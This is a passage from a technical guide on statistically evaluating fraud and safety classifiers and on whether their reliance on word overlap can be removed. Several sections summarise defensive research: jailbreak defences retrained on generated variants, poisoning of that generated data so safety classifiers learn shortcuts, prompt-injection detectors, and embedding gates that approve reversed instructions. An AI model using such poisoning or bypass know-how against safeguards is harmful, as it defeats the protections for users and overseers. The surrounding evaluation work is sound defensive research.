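Suppose two filters score 88% and 80% on the same 100 paraphrased frauds. If each had seen a different set of 100 messages, the standard error of the difference would be about 5 points, and a difference of 8 could easily be chance ($p \approx 0.12$). But they saw the same messages, so the evaluator can compare their answers one by one:

| | Filter B right | Filter B wrong |
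|---|---|---|
| Filter A right | 78 | 10 |
| Filter A wrong | 2 | 10 |

*McNemar's test* uses only the 12 messages on which the filters disagree. If the filters were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2, in either direction, would be 3.9%.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, used a one-sided version of the test, which gives 1.9% here, because they wanted to know only whether changes that make a language model more efficient had made it worse. An evaluator should use the one-sided version only if they chose the direction in advance. Kübler and colleagues also show how much precision the pairing can add. For two models that are each about 50% accurate and disagree on 10% of items, ignoring the pairing makes the standard error about 2.2 times too large.

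When there are few disagreements, the exact test is too cautious. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found that a *mid-p* version works well for small and moderate samples. It counts only half the probability of the observed split, which gives a p-value of 2.2% here.

The same test can compare one filter's answers on the originals with its answers on their paraphrases. Comparing many filters raises the chance of a false finding, so the evaluator should adjust for the number of comparisons. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, a study of five language models answering the same 100 orthodontic questions, used McNemar's test with *Holm's adjustment*. For three comparisons, the evaluator checks whether the smallest $p$-value is below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the largest below 0.05, stopping at the first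 that misses its threshold.

### Why 100 paraphrases may be worth only 18

If a filter misses one rewording of a gift-card fraud, it will probably miss others. Ten paraphrases of the same source sentence therefore provide less information than ten paraphrases of different ones. With $m$ items from each source, the *effective sample size* is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of items and $\rho$ is the *within-source correlation*, the correlation between the results on two items from the same source. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. For 100 paraphrases, 10 from each of 10 sources, with a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is $1 + 9 \times 0.5 = 5.5$, so the test gives about as much information as 18 independent items.

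| Sources | Paraphrases of each | Total | Effective size at $\rho = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 18 |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 19 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 33 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 67 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

Doubling the number of sources nearly doubles the effective sample size, even if the total number of paraphrases stays the same, while doubling the paraphrases per source barely increases it. In the invented example, the linear model caught 55 of 100 paraphrased frauds. If each came from a different source, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 45% to 65%. With 10 sources and a correlation of 0.5, it would run from 32% to 78%.

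#### How large the correlation is in practice

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested the formula on a benchmark of school maths problems with many variants of each problem template. The within-template correlation was about 0.74. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, a language model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws. With ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time.

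The correlation can be even higher. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of maintenance advice for industrial equipment, each rule produces about 45 questions, and their correlation averages 0.896. This widens the margin of error from 1.2 points to 7.5 and leaves the top three models statistically indistinguishable. But Qiu found a correlation of only about 0.04 between software-repair tasks from the same project, so an evaluator has to estimate the correlation for each test and classifier.

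Bayizere's test set is an extreme case, with 17,942 rows made from nine sentences and half of them from a single sentence. His evaluation program counts sentences instead of rows and does not report any score on this set. He calculates that confirming that a classifier exceeds 82% accuracy would take 710 distinct sentences if its true accuracy were 86%.

#### Calculating intervals and tests by source

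The usual remedy is to resample whole sources. The program draws sources at random with replacement, includes every item from each, recomputes the score, and repeats this thousands of times. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples questions with all their paraphrases for this reason. If the four cells contain edits of the same stored frauds, each time the program draws a fraud it should include that fraud's edits from all four cells.

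Resampling sources works poorly when there are few of them. In Qiu's experiment, resampling ten templates gave 95% intervals that contained the true score only 85% of the time. Multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$ raised this to 93%. Here $m$ is the number of test inputs per template, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same template, which Qiu estimated from other templates. Qiu recommends estimating $\rho$ from earlier results or from a pilot with at least 15 sources.

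McNemar's test also assumes independent items. Suppose the 100 paraphrases in the two-filter comparison came from 10 sources, and all 10 that only filter A caught were rewordings of the same fraud. Filter A's advantage would then rest on one fraud. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma*, which compares patients' answers with those of their relatives, gives an adjusted test for grouped data:

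$$\chi^2 = \frac{\left(\sum_k d_k\right)^2}{\sum_k d_k^2}, \qquad d_k = \frac{b_k - c_k}{n_k}$$

For source $k$, $d_k = (b_k - c_k)/n_k$, where $b_k$ is the number of items that only filter A got right, $c_k$ is the number that only filter B got right, and $n_k$ is the total number of items. The fraud that favours A has $d = 10/10 = 1$. If the two items that only B got right also share a source, that source has $d = -2/10 = -0.2$. The test statistic is the square of the sum of the $d$ values, divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is $0.8^2/1.04$, or 0.62, far below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. Without the adjustment for shared sources, the statistic would be 5.33.

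### Other reasons for a drop

A filter may do worse on edited messages for reasons unrelated to word overlap. Each has its own control:

| Possible cause | Control |
|---|---|
| the edit changed the correct label | have people relabel the items without seeing the originals, then score only the confirmed ones |
| the edited items are harder | measure human accuracy on the originals and the edited items |
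| the edited items are longer or shorter | compare items of similar length, or include length in the regression |
| the writer's style is unfamiliar | score light revisions by the same writer |

*Break, Perturb, Build* (2021) uses the label control on automatically edited questions. It reports scores for the full set and for the items that paid online workers confirmed as valid. The confirmed items contain a different mix of edits, which can change the score by itself, for example if workers reject negations more often than quotations. An evaluator should therefore compare the scores within each type of edit.

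To check whether the edited items were harder, Gardner and colleagues answered at least 100 original items and their edited versions for each of four datasets. Nobody answered items they had written. On film reviews, human accuracy barely changed (94.3% and 93.9%), while BERT's fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, so harder items can't explain much of BERT's drop. On Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset, people lost 6.8 points and the model lost 15.1, so nearly half of the model's drop could be due to harder or less clear questions. With samples of this size, differences of a few points may be due to chance, and the items that are hard for people aren't always the ones that are hard for classifiers.

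### What each pattern of results supports

In this table, "high" means close to the filter's accuracy on unedited messages of the same class, unless the last column gives another reading. "Low" means well below that accuracy. The conclusions hold only if the controls have ruled out the other causes and the differences exceed the margin of error calculated by source.

| Marker-deleted frauds | Paraphrased frauds | High-overlap genuine | Unrelated genuine | Conclusion |
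|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | low | low | high | The filter behaves like an overlap matcher on these messages. Reliance on many individual words could give the same pattern. |
| high | high | high | high | There is no sign that the filter relies on word overlap for these kinds of edit. It may still fail on others. |
| high | low | high | high | The filter needs familiar wording to recognise a fraud. An overlap matcher with a high threshold can produce this pattern. |
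| high | high | low | high | The filter recognises the subject in new words but misses changes that reverse the label, such as negation. |
| high | high | low | low | The filter flags too much. Check the threshold before drawing conclusions about overlap. |
| low | low | high | high | If the filter catches the unedited frauds, it depends on the deleted markers or on near-exact copies. If it misses those too, it flags too little. |
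| about 50% | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% | The filter is doing no better than guessing, so its small agreement gap is not a good sign. |

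## Whether retraining, embeddings or larger models remove the reliance on overlap

A developer whose filter fails on paraphrased frauds or on genuine messages that resemble frauds can use a larger model, compare meanings instead of words, or change the training data. All of these can help, but some can also raise a test score while the filter still matches words, so the evaluator has to repeat the similarity measurements after every change.

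### Larger models and longer training

Bandel and colleagues showed in 2022 that size and training time can matter a great deal. They trained models of two sizes on MNLI, for either one or six passes over the data, and tested them on high-overlap pairs from HANS. The last two columns give accuracy on the pairs where the overlap rule gives the wrong answer:

| Model | Ordinary MNLI pairs, six passes | Rule wrong, one pass | Rule wrong, six passes |
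|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 3.6% | 43.5% |
| BERT-large | 85.8% | 27.6% | 68.0% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.1% | 9.7% | 76.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.3% | 81.4% | 92.4% |

The ordinary scores differ by less than 5 points, while the scores in the last column differ by almost 49. RoBERTa-large also got 99.6% of the other pairs right, so it had nearly solved this part of HANS.

Paraphrase detection improved much less. After six passes, RoBERTa-large correctly classified 94.8% of the paraphrases in PAWS but only 23.9% of the non-paraphrases. The best model, ELECTRA-large, reached 42.0% on the non-paraphrases.

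Bandel and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from the few training examples that contradict the overlap rule. If so, a larger model won't help much when the training data contains no such examples, as in a fraud filter whose legitimate training messages look nothing like fraud.

Increasing model size also does little against some other shortcuts. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, trained BERT-style classifiers to recognise toxic comments in a collection where mentions of certain social groups are associated with toxicity. Going from 3.3 million to 120.4 million parameters raised accuracy from 38.1% to 42.2% on the combination of group and label where it was lowest, while overall accuracy stayed at about 92%. They trained each size only once, so even the small gain is uncertain.

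#### Current language models

Developers now often ask a large language model for a label without training it on the task. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight such models in November 2026 by deleting words that a reader would need. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{edited}} - c}{s_{\text{original}} - c}$$

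Here $s$ is the model's score and $c$ is the score from guessing. OLMo 3 32B, for example, scored 89.3% on MNLI and kept 70% of its advantage over guessing when all the nouns were gone, or about 72.5% accuracy. On ANLI, a collection of items written to fool strong models, it kept only 19%. OLMo 3 7B, trained on the same data, kept 68% on MNLI and 14% on ANLI, so the 32B model was about equally affected despite being more than four times as large.

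MNLI has been public for years, so the models might have been trained on its items. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had two other language models write new items based on recent Wikipedia text. Some items followed MNLI's style, and others avoided its best-known clues to the label, such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers checked the labels.

| Words left in the new items | Advantage kept, MNLI style | Advantage kept, giveaways avoided |
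|---|---|---|
| all except nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| only nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

When the nouns were removed, every model kept more of its advantage on the MNLI-style items than on the other kind. When words like "not" and "never" were removed instead, all seven models tested kept less of it on the MNLI-style items. The models could therefore exploit these words in texts they had never seen. The exact percentages are less reliable than the reversal, because the two kinds of item also differed in length and usually only one volunteer checked each label.

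With no words deleted, the models scored 93% to 98% on the items without giveaways, so the results don't show that they need such cues. A model that can do the task may still use a shortcut when the proper evidence is missing.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also tested whether overlap with training data had an effect, using the public data behind the OLMo models. Items whose source text appeared in that data lost about as much accuracy as the others. But the matches were mostly premises without labels, and the search found only exact copies, so this is weak evidence about a filter trained on labelled frauds.

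Nearest-training similarity is hard to define for a prompted model because the model has no training set for the task. If the developer puts example frauds in the prompt, the evaluator can measure each test message's similarity to those examples instead.

### Embeddings in place of words

Sentence embeddings address the matcher's most obvious weakness, which is that it treats words like "wire" and "transfer" as unrelated tokens. An embedding model has learned to give similar vectors to texts that use either word. In Gupta's purchasing data, embeddings narrowed the gap between repeated and new descriptions but did not close it.

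A text and a near-copy that negates it also have similar embeddings. One reason is that many embedding models average the vectors of all the tokens in a text, so adding "not" to a long message changes the average only slightly. Another is that the usual training and benchmarks reward a model for recognising a shared topic, which negation doesn't change.

In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) compared one headline, "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", with a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", and with a negated version of the original. Eight of nine models gave the negated version the higher cosine similarity to the original, and the ninth scored the two equally. One popular model scored the paraphrase 0.88 and the negation 0.96.

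The example is worse than average. In a large set of sentence pairs that people rated as nearly equivalent, the paraphrase was closer than the negation 77% of the time. For pairs rated only roughly equivalent, the negation was closer about half the time.

Even recent models with billions of parameters struggle with other edits. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested whether embedding models place a text closer to its paraphrase than to a similarly worded text with a different meaning. The models were almost always right when the similarly worded text named a different person or thing, but they struggled when it changed a property, such as a colour, or swapped who did what to whom. The landlord's message about returning a deposit, which uses exactly the same words as the rental scam, is one of these harder edits.

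#### Is the information missing, or only the threshold wrong?

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, examined software that uses embeddings to check whether a rewritten instruction keeps its meaning. The software flagged a rewrite if the cosine similarity fell below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, including one that turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug". All of them scored at least 0.83, so the software flagged none.

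In Frias's examples, reversed instructions had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.72 to the original, while full paraphrases had about 0.06. Embeddings seem to fail when these two groups are compared, because nearly every reversal scores higher than nearly every paraphrase. Frias therefore also compared reversals with paraphrases that shared as many words with the original. The two best embedding models separated these two groups with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90, but the model in the audited software remained close to chance.

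So the better embeddings contain information about the reversal, but a single similarity threshold captures it poorly. The best thresholds for high-overlap and low-overlap pairs typically differed by about 0.26. Frias tried to correct for this with a logistic regression on both cosine and Jaccard similarity. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) was 75% on one set of rewrites not used in the fitting, but 53% on another set, written separately, where wording and meaning were related differently. The study is small, with ten pairs of each kind per task, but this drop is a good reason to test any such correction on texts by a different writer.

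Cao's remedy was to reweight the embedding itself. For a text $t$, a paraphrase $p$ and a negation $n$, the contribution of dimension $k$ to telling them apart is

$$v_k = \frac{t_k\,p_k}{\lVert t\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert} - \frac{t_k\,n_k}{\lVert t\rVert\,\lVert n\rVert}$$

Cao averaged this over many examples and gave more weight to the dimensions with the highest values. This improved the handling of negation without retraining the embedding model. Cao recommends the new weights only for tasks where negation matters, because other tasks depend more on topic. A fraud filter depends on both negation and topic, so a developer would have to check that the reweighted version still catches paraphrased frauds.

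### Training on paraphrases

The developer can also have a language model write variants of known frauds and add them to the training set. This helps even a pure overlap matcher, because a reworded fraud that shares few words with the original may closely match one of the stored variants. The matcher then recognises more wordings but still relies on word overlap, and each added variant can cause new false alarms.

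#### Rapid Response

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, used generated variants to update a chatbot's defences after it encountered a new *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get past its safeguards. For each of six jailbreak strategies, a language model wrote up to 1,000 prompts that imitated an observed example but made a different request. The researchers used these prompts to update several kinds of defence, then tested each defence on new attacks that used the same strategies and on modified versions of those strategies.

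Fine-tuning a neural classifier worked best. With one observed example per strategy, it reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% on the familiar strategies and 93.6% on the modified ones. Automatically written search patterns also did very well on the familiar strategies, but both they and a linear classifier on embeddings lost much more of their effectiveness on the modified ones.

When Peng and colleagues filled the training set with repetitions of the observed examples instead of generated variants, attacks succeeded against the fine-tuned classifier about 12% of the time, averaged over both tests. With the full set of variants, they succeeded 1.3% of the time. The fine-tuned classifier refused hardly any more harmless requests than before, so it wasn't simply flagging everything. These experiments used models from 2024, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

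In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) report that production systems now use this approach. They also show that attackers can corrupt the generated data so that the classifier learns shortcuts such as a text's format or a company's name. Developers should therefore repeat the tests on real messages after each update.

#### Training for consistency

Pinneri and Louizos used paraphrases without adding any labels. They computed one target score for each set of paraphrases and trained the guard model to move all its scores in the set towards that target. Using the average score as the target reduced disagreement within sets, partly by pushing scores towards "safe", but it also lowered accuracy. They therefore chose a target that was usually more cautious than the average.

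Paraphrases changed the verdict less often in all six models, by 58% on average. For the larger Llama Guard model, the average rate fell from 44.5% to 24.7%, while accuracy on a separate safety benchmark rose from 72.5% to 74.5%. The safety score for the statement about keeping mentally disabled people away from society fell from 0.26 to 0.09, and the score for its kinder-sounding paraphrase fell from 0.87 to 0.25.

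They also tested styles absent from training, such as legal language and pirate talk. Results improved in 14 of 18 comparisons across models and confidence levels, and got worse in the other 4. Three of those four involved responses that the models had confidently classified as safe.

A filter that flags nothing is perfectly consistent, so consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. This training also doesn't teach a model to treat "pay the fee" and "never pay the fee" differently, so the model has to pass the counterfactual test separately.

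#### Why the same generator can't supply the test

If one language model writes both the training variants and the test paraphrases, the test mainly measures whether the classifier has learned the patterns in that model's writing. Removing near-duplicates doesn't solve this. In Rai's prompt-injection data, 79.9% of the distinct four-word sequences in the malicious test documents never occurred in the training data, yet the generator had used the same attack templates for both training and test data.

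Akhi's detector shows that success on familiar attack types can be misleading. It caught every attack of the two types in its training data, while protectai-v2, which had not trained on that dataset, caught 78.9% of one and 80.5% of the other. On the whole test, which included other types, Akhi's detector was right 75.5% of the time and protectai-v2 93.6%. Akhi's detector had an F1 score of 77.9%, slightly below the 79.5% that a rule would get by flagging everything.

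Pinneri and Louizos acknowledge that their training paraphrases may be similar in style to their tests, and recommend testing on paraphrases written by people. Peng and colleagues partly avoided this problem because their test prompts came from separate attack programs rather than the model that wrote the training variants. A fraud-filter developer can do something similar by setting aside some source frauds and at least one writer for the test before generating any training data.

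### Training on label-reversing edits

Paraphrases teach a classifier that different words can have the same label. Label-reversing edits teach it that nearly the same words can have different labels. For a linear classifier, the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose training gives equal and opposite coefficients to a fraud $x$ and its genuine edit $x'$. Together they add

$$a\,x - a\,x' = a\,(x - x')$$

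to the weights. Every word the two messages share cancels out. "Pay the customs fee with gift cards" and "Never pay the customs fee with gift cards" leave only a negative weight on "never".

This pair therefore stops "customs" and "gift cards" from counting as evidence of fraud on their own, but it also teaches the classifier to treat "never" as a sign that a message is legitimate. The word effects of the rental scam and its role reversal cancel out, so the classifier learns nothing from them. A neural network that takes word order into account can learn more from such pairs, but it may also learn the habits of whoever wrote the edits.

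Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton popularised the method in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2020). They had people revise film reviews and sentence pairs so that the label changed. Classifiers trained only on the originals did badly on the revised texts, and vice versa, but classifiers trained on both did well on both. Later results were mixed. Joshi and He found in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2022) that models could fail to use helpful features that the editors hadn't changed, and that a lack of variety in the edits limited the benefit. A developer who adds negated fraud examples to the training data should therefore test on quotations and role reversals as well as on new negations.

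### UNMASK: finding shortcuts and training against them

Paraphrases and label-reversing edits don't require the developer to know which shortcut the classifier uses. *UNMASK*, by Ravuru and Srivastava, tries to identify the shortcut first. It works in five steps:

1. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a short program that returns true or false for any text, such as whether the hypothesis contains "never".
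2. The system runs these programs on the training data and keeps the patterns that are statistically associated with a label, provided the association also holds in a second portion of the data.
3. It checks whether the classifier predicts that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong. For patterns that pass, a language model edits the pattern out while preserving the meaning. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a different language model checks the meaning.
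4. The system measures how far the edit lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label.
5. It retrains the classifier on data where each confirmed pattern is equally common with every label, or uses the patterns to reweight the training examples.

On MNLI, the second step produced ten patterns, including three forms of word overlap between premise and hypothesis. BERT depended on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. One pattern had an odds ratio of 10, but neither model relied on it, so a strong association in the data did not guarantee that a model would use it.

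The best retraining method raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 12.58 points, to 65.0%, and lowered accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs by at most 1.2 points. Guessing would score 50% on HANS, so BERT was still poor. RoBERTa started higher, at 74.5%, and gained 4.08 points. With no special correction, RoBERTa-large averaged 96% in Bandel and colleagues' experiments, though on only one part of HANS. Where a larger model is affordable, it is the obvious baseline for any correction. Fomin's attempts at balancing and reweighting did not eliminate the gap on held-out datasets, which is another reason not to assume that a correction will work on other datasets.

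#### What the edits add to marker deletion

Deleting a marker leaves a gap in the text and may change its label. UNMASK rewrites the text so that it still makes sense, and 94 of 100 audited edits kept the correct label. Measuring the change in probability also reveals partial dependence that counting changed verdicts would miss. However, UNMASK often removes several patterns together, so the measured change can overstate the effect of each one.

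The method could test 13 word patterns in two collections of film reviews and found none that BERT exploited, since removing them barely changed its predictions. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this the expected result, because words like "awful" express the opinion that the classifier is supposed to detect. But a classifier that adds up small contributions from hundreds of words would also barely react to losing one of them. So this result, which comes from a single training run, doesn't rule out a general reliance on vocabulary.

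UNMASK also searches only for patterns within an input, so it wouldn't find that a filter compares messages with stored frauds. An evaluator could add this pattern by hand, as a program that returns true when a message's highest Jaccard similarity to a stored fraud is at least 0.5. Rewording a message so that the program returns false, while preserving the message's meaning, would then produce a paraphrase test.

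### Keeping the matcher for known texts

A developer may not need to remove overlap matching. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), which reviews defences against prompt injection, describes hand-written rules as fast and precise on known attack wording but easy to bypass with paraphrases. A fraud filter could use an explicit matcher to catch repeats of known frauds and pass everything else to a second classifier, as Gupta's product does when it looks up existing codes before predicting new ones.

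The second classifier then needs a score of its own on the messages that the matcher lets through. Here is an invented example with 1,000 frauds:

| Frauds | Number | Caught by the matcher | Caught by the second classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| near-copies of stored frauds | 600 | 600 | 588 |
| all others | 400 | 0 | 200 |
| total | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 788 (79%) |

Together, the two catch 80% of the frauds. But the second classifier adds only the 200 it catches among the 400 that the matcher misses, so its relevant score is 50%. Most of the frauds counted in its 79% score are ones the matcher already catches.

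Its alarms will also be correct less often than in a test on all messages. Suppose 100 of 10,000 incoming messages are frauds, 60 of them near-copies as before, and the second classifier wrongly flags 1% of the 9,900 genuine messages. Tested on all the messages, it raises about 79 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so 44% are correct. Once the matcher removes the 60 near-copies, the classifier raises 20 correct alarms and the same 99 false ones, so only 17% are correct.

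The matcher needs a strict rule because the messages it flags never reach the second classifier, which therefore can't correct false alarms. Even a very high Jaccard threshold would still flag the landlord's message. Requiring the same words in the same order, after standardising case and punctuation, would avoid that false alarm. The developer could also send looser matches to a person for review.

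The messages that reach the second classifier change whenever the developer stores a new fraud, so the evaluator should rerun the matcher on the test set after each update and score the second classifier only on the messages the matcher still lets through.
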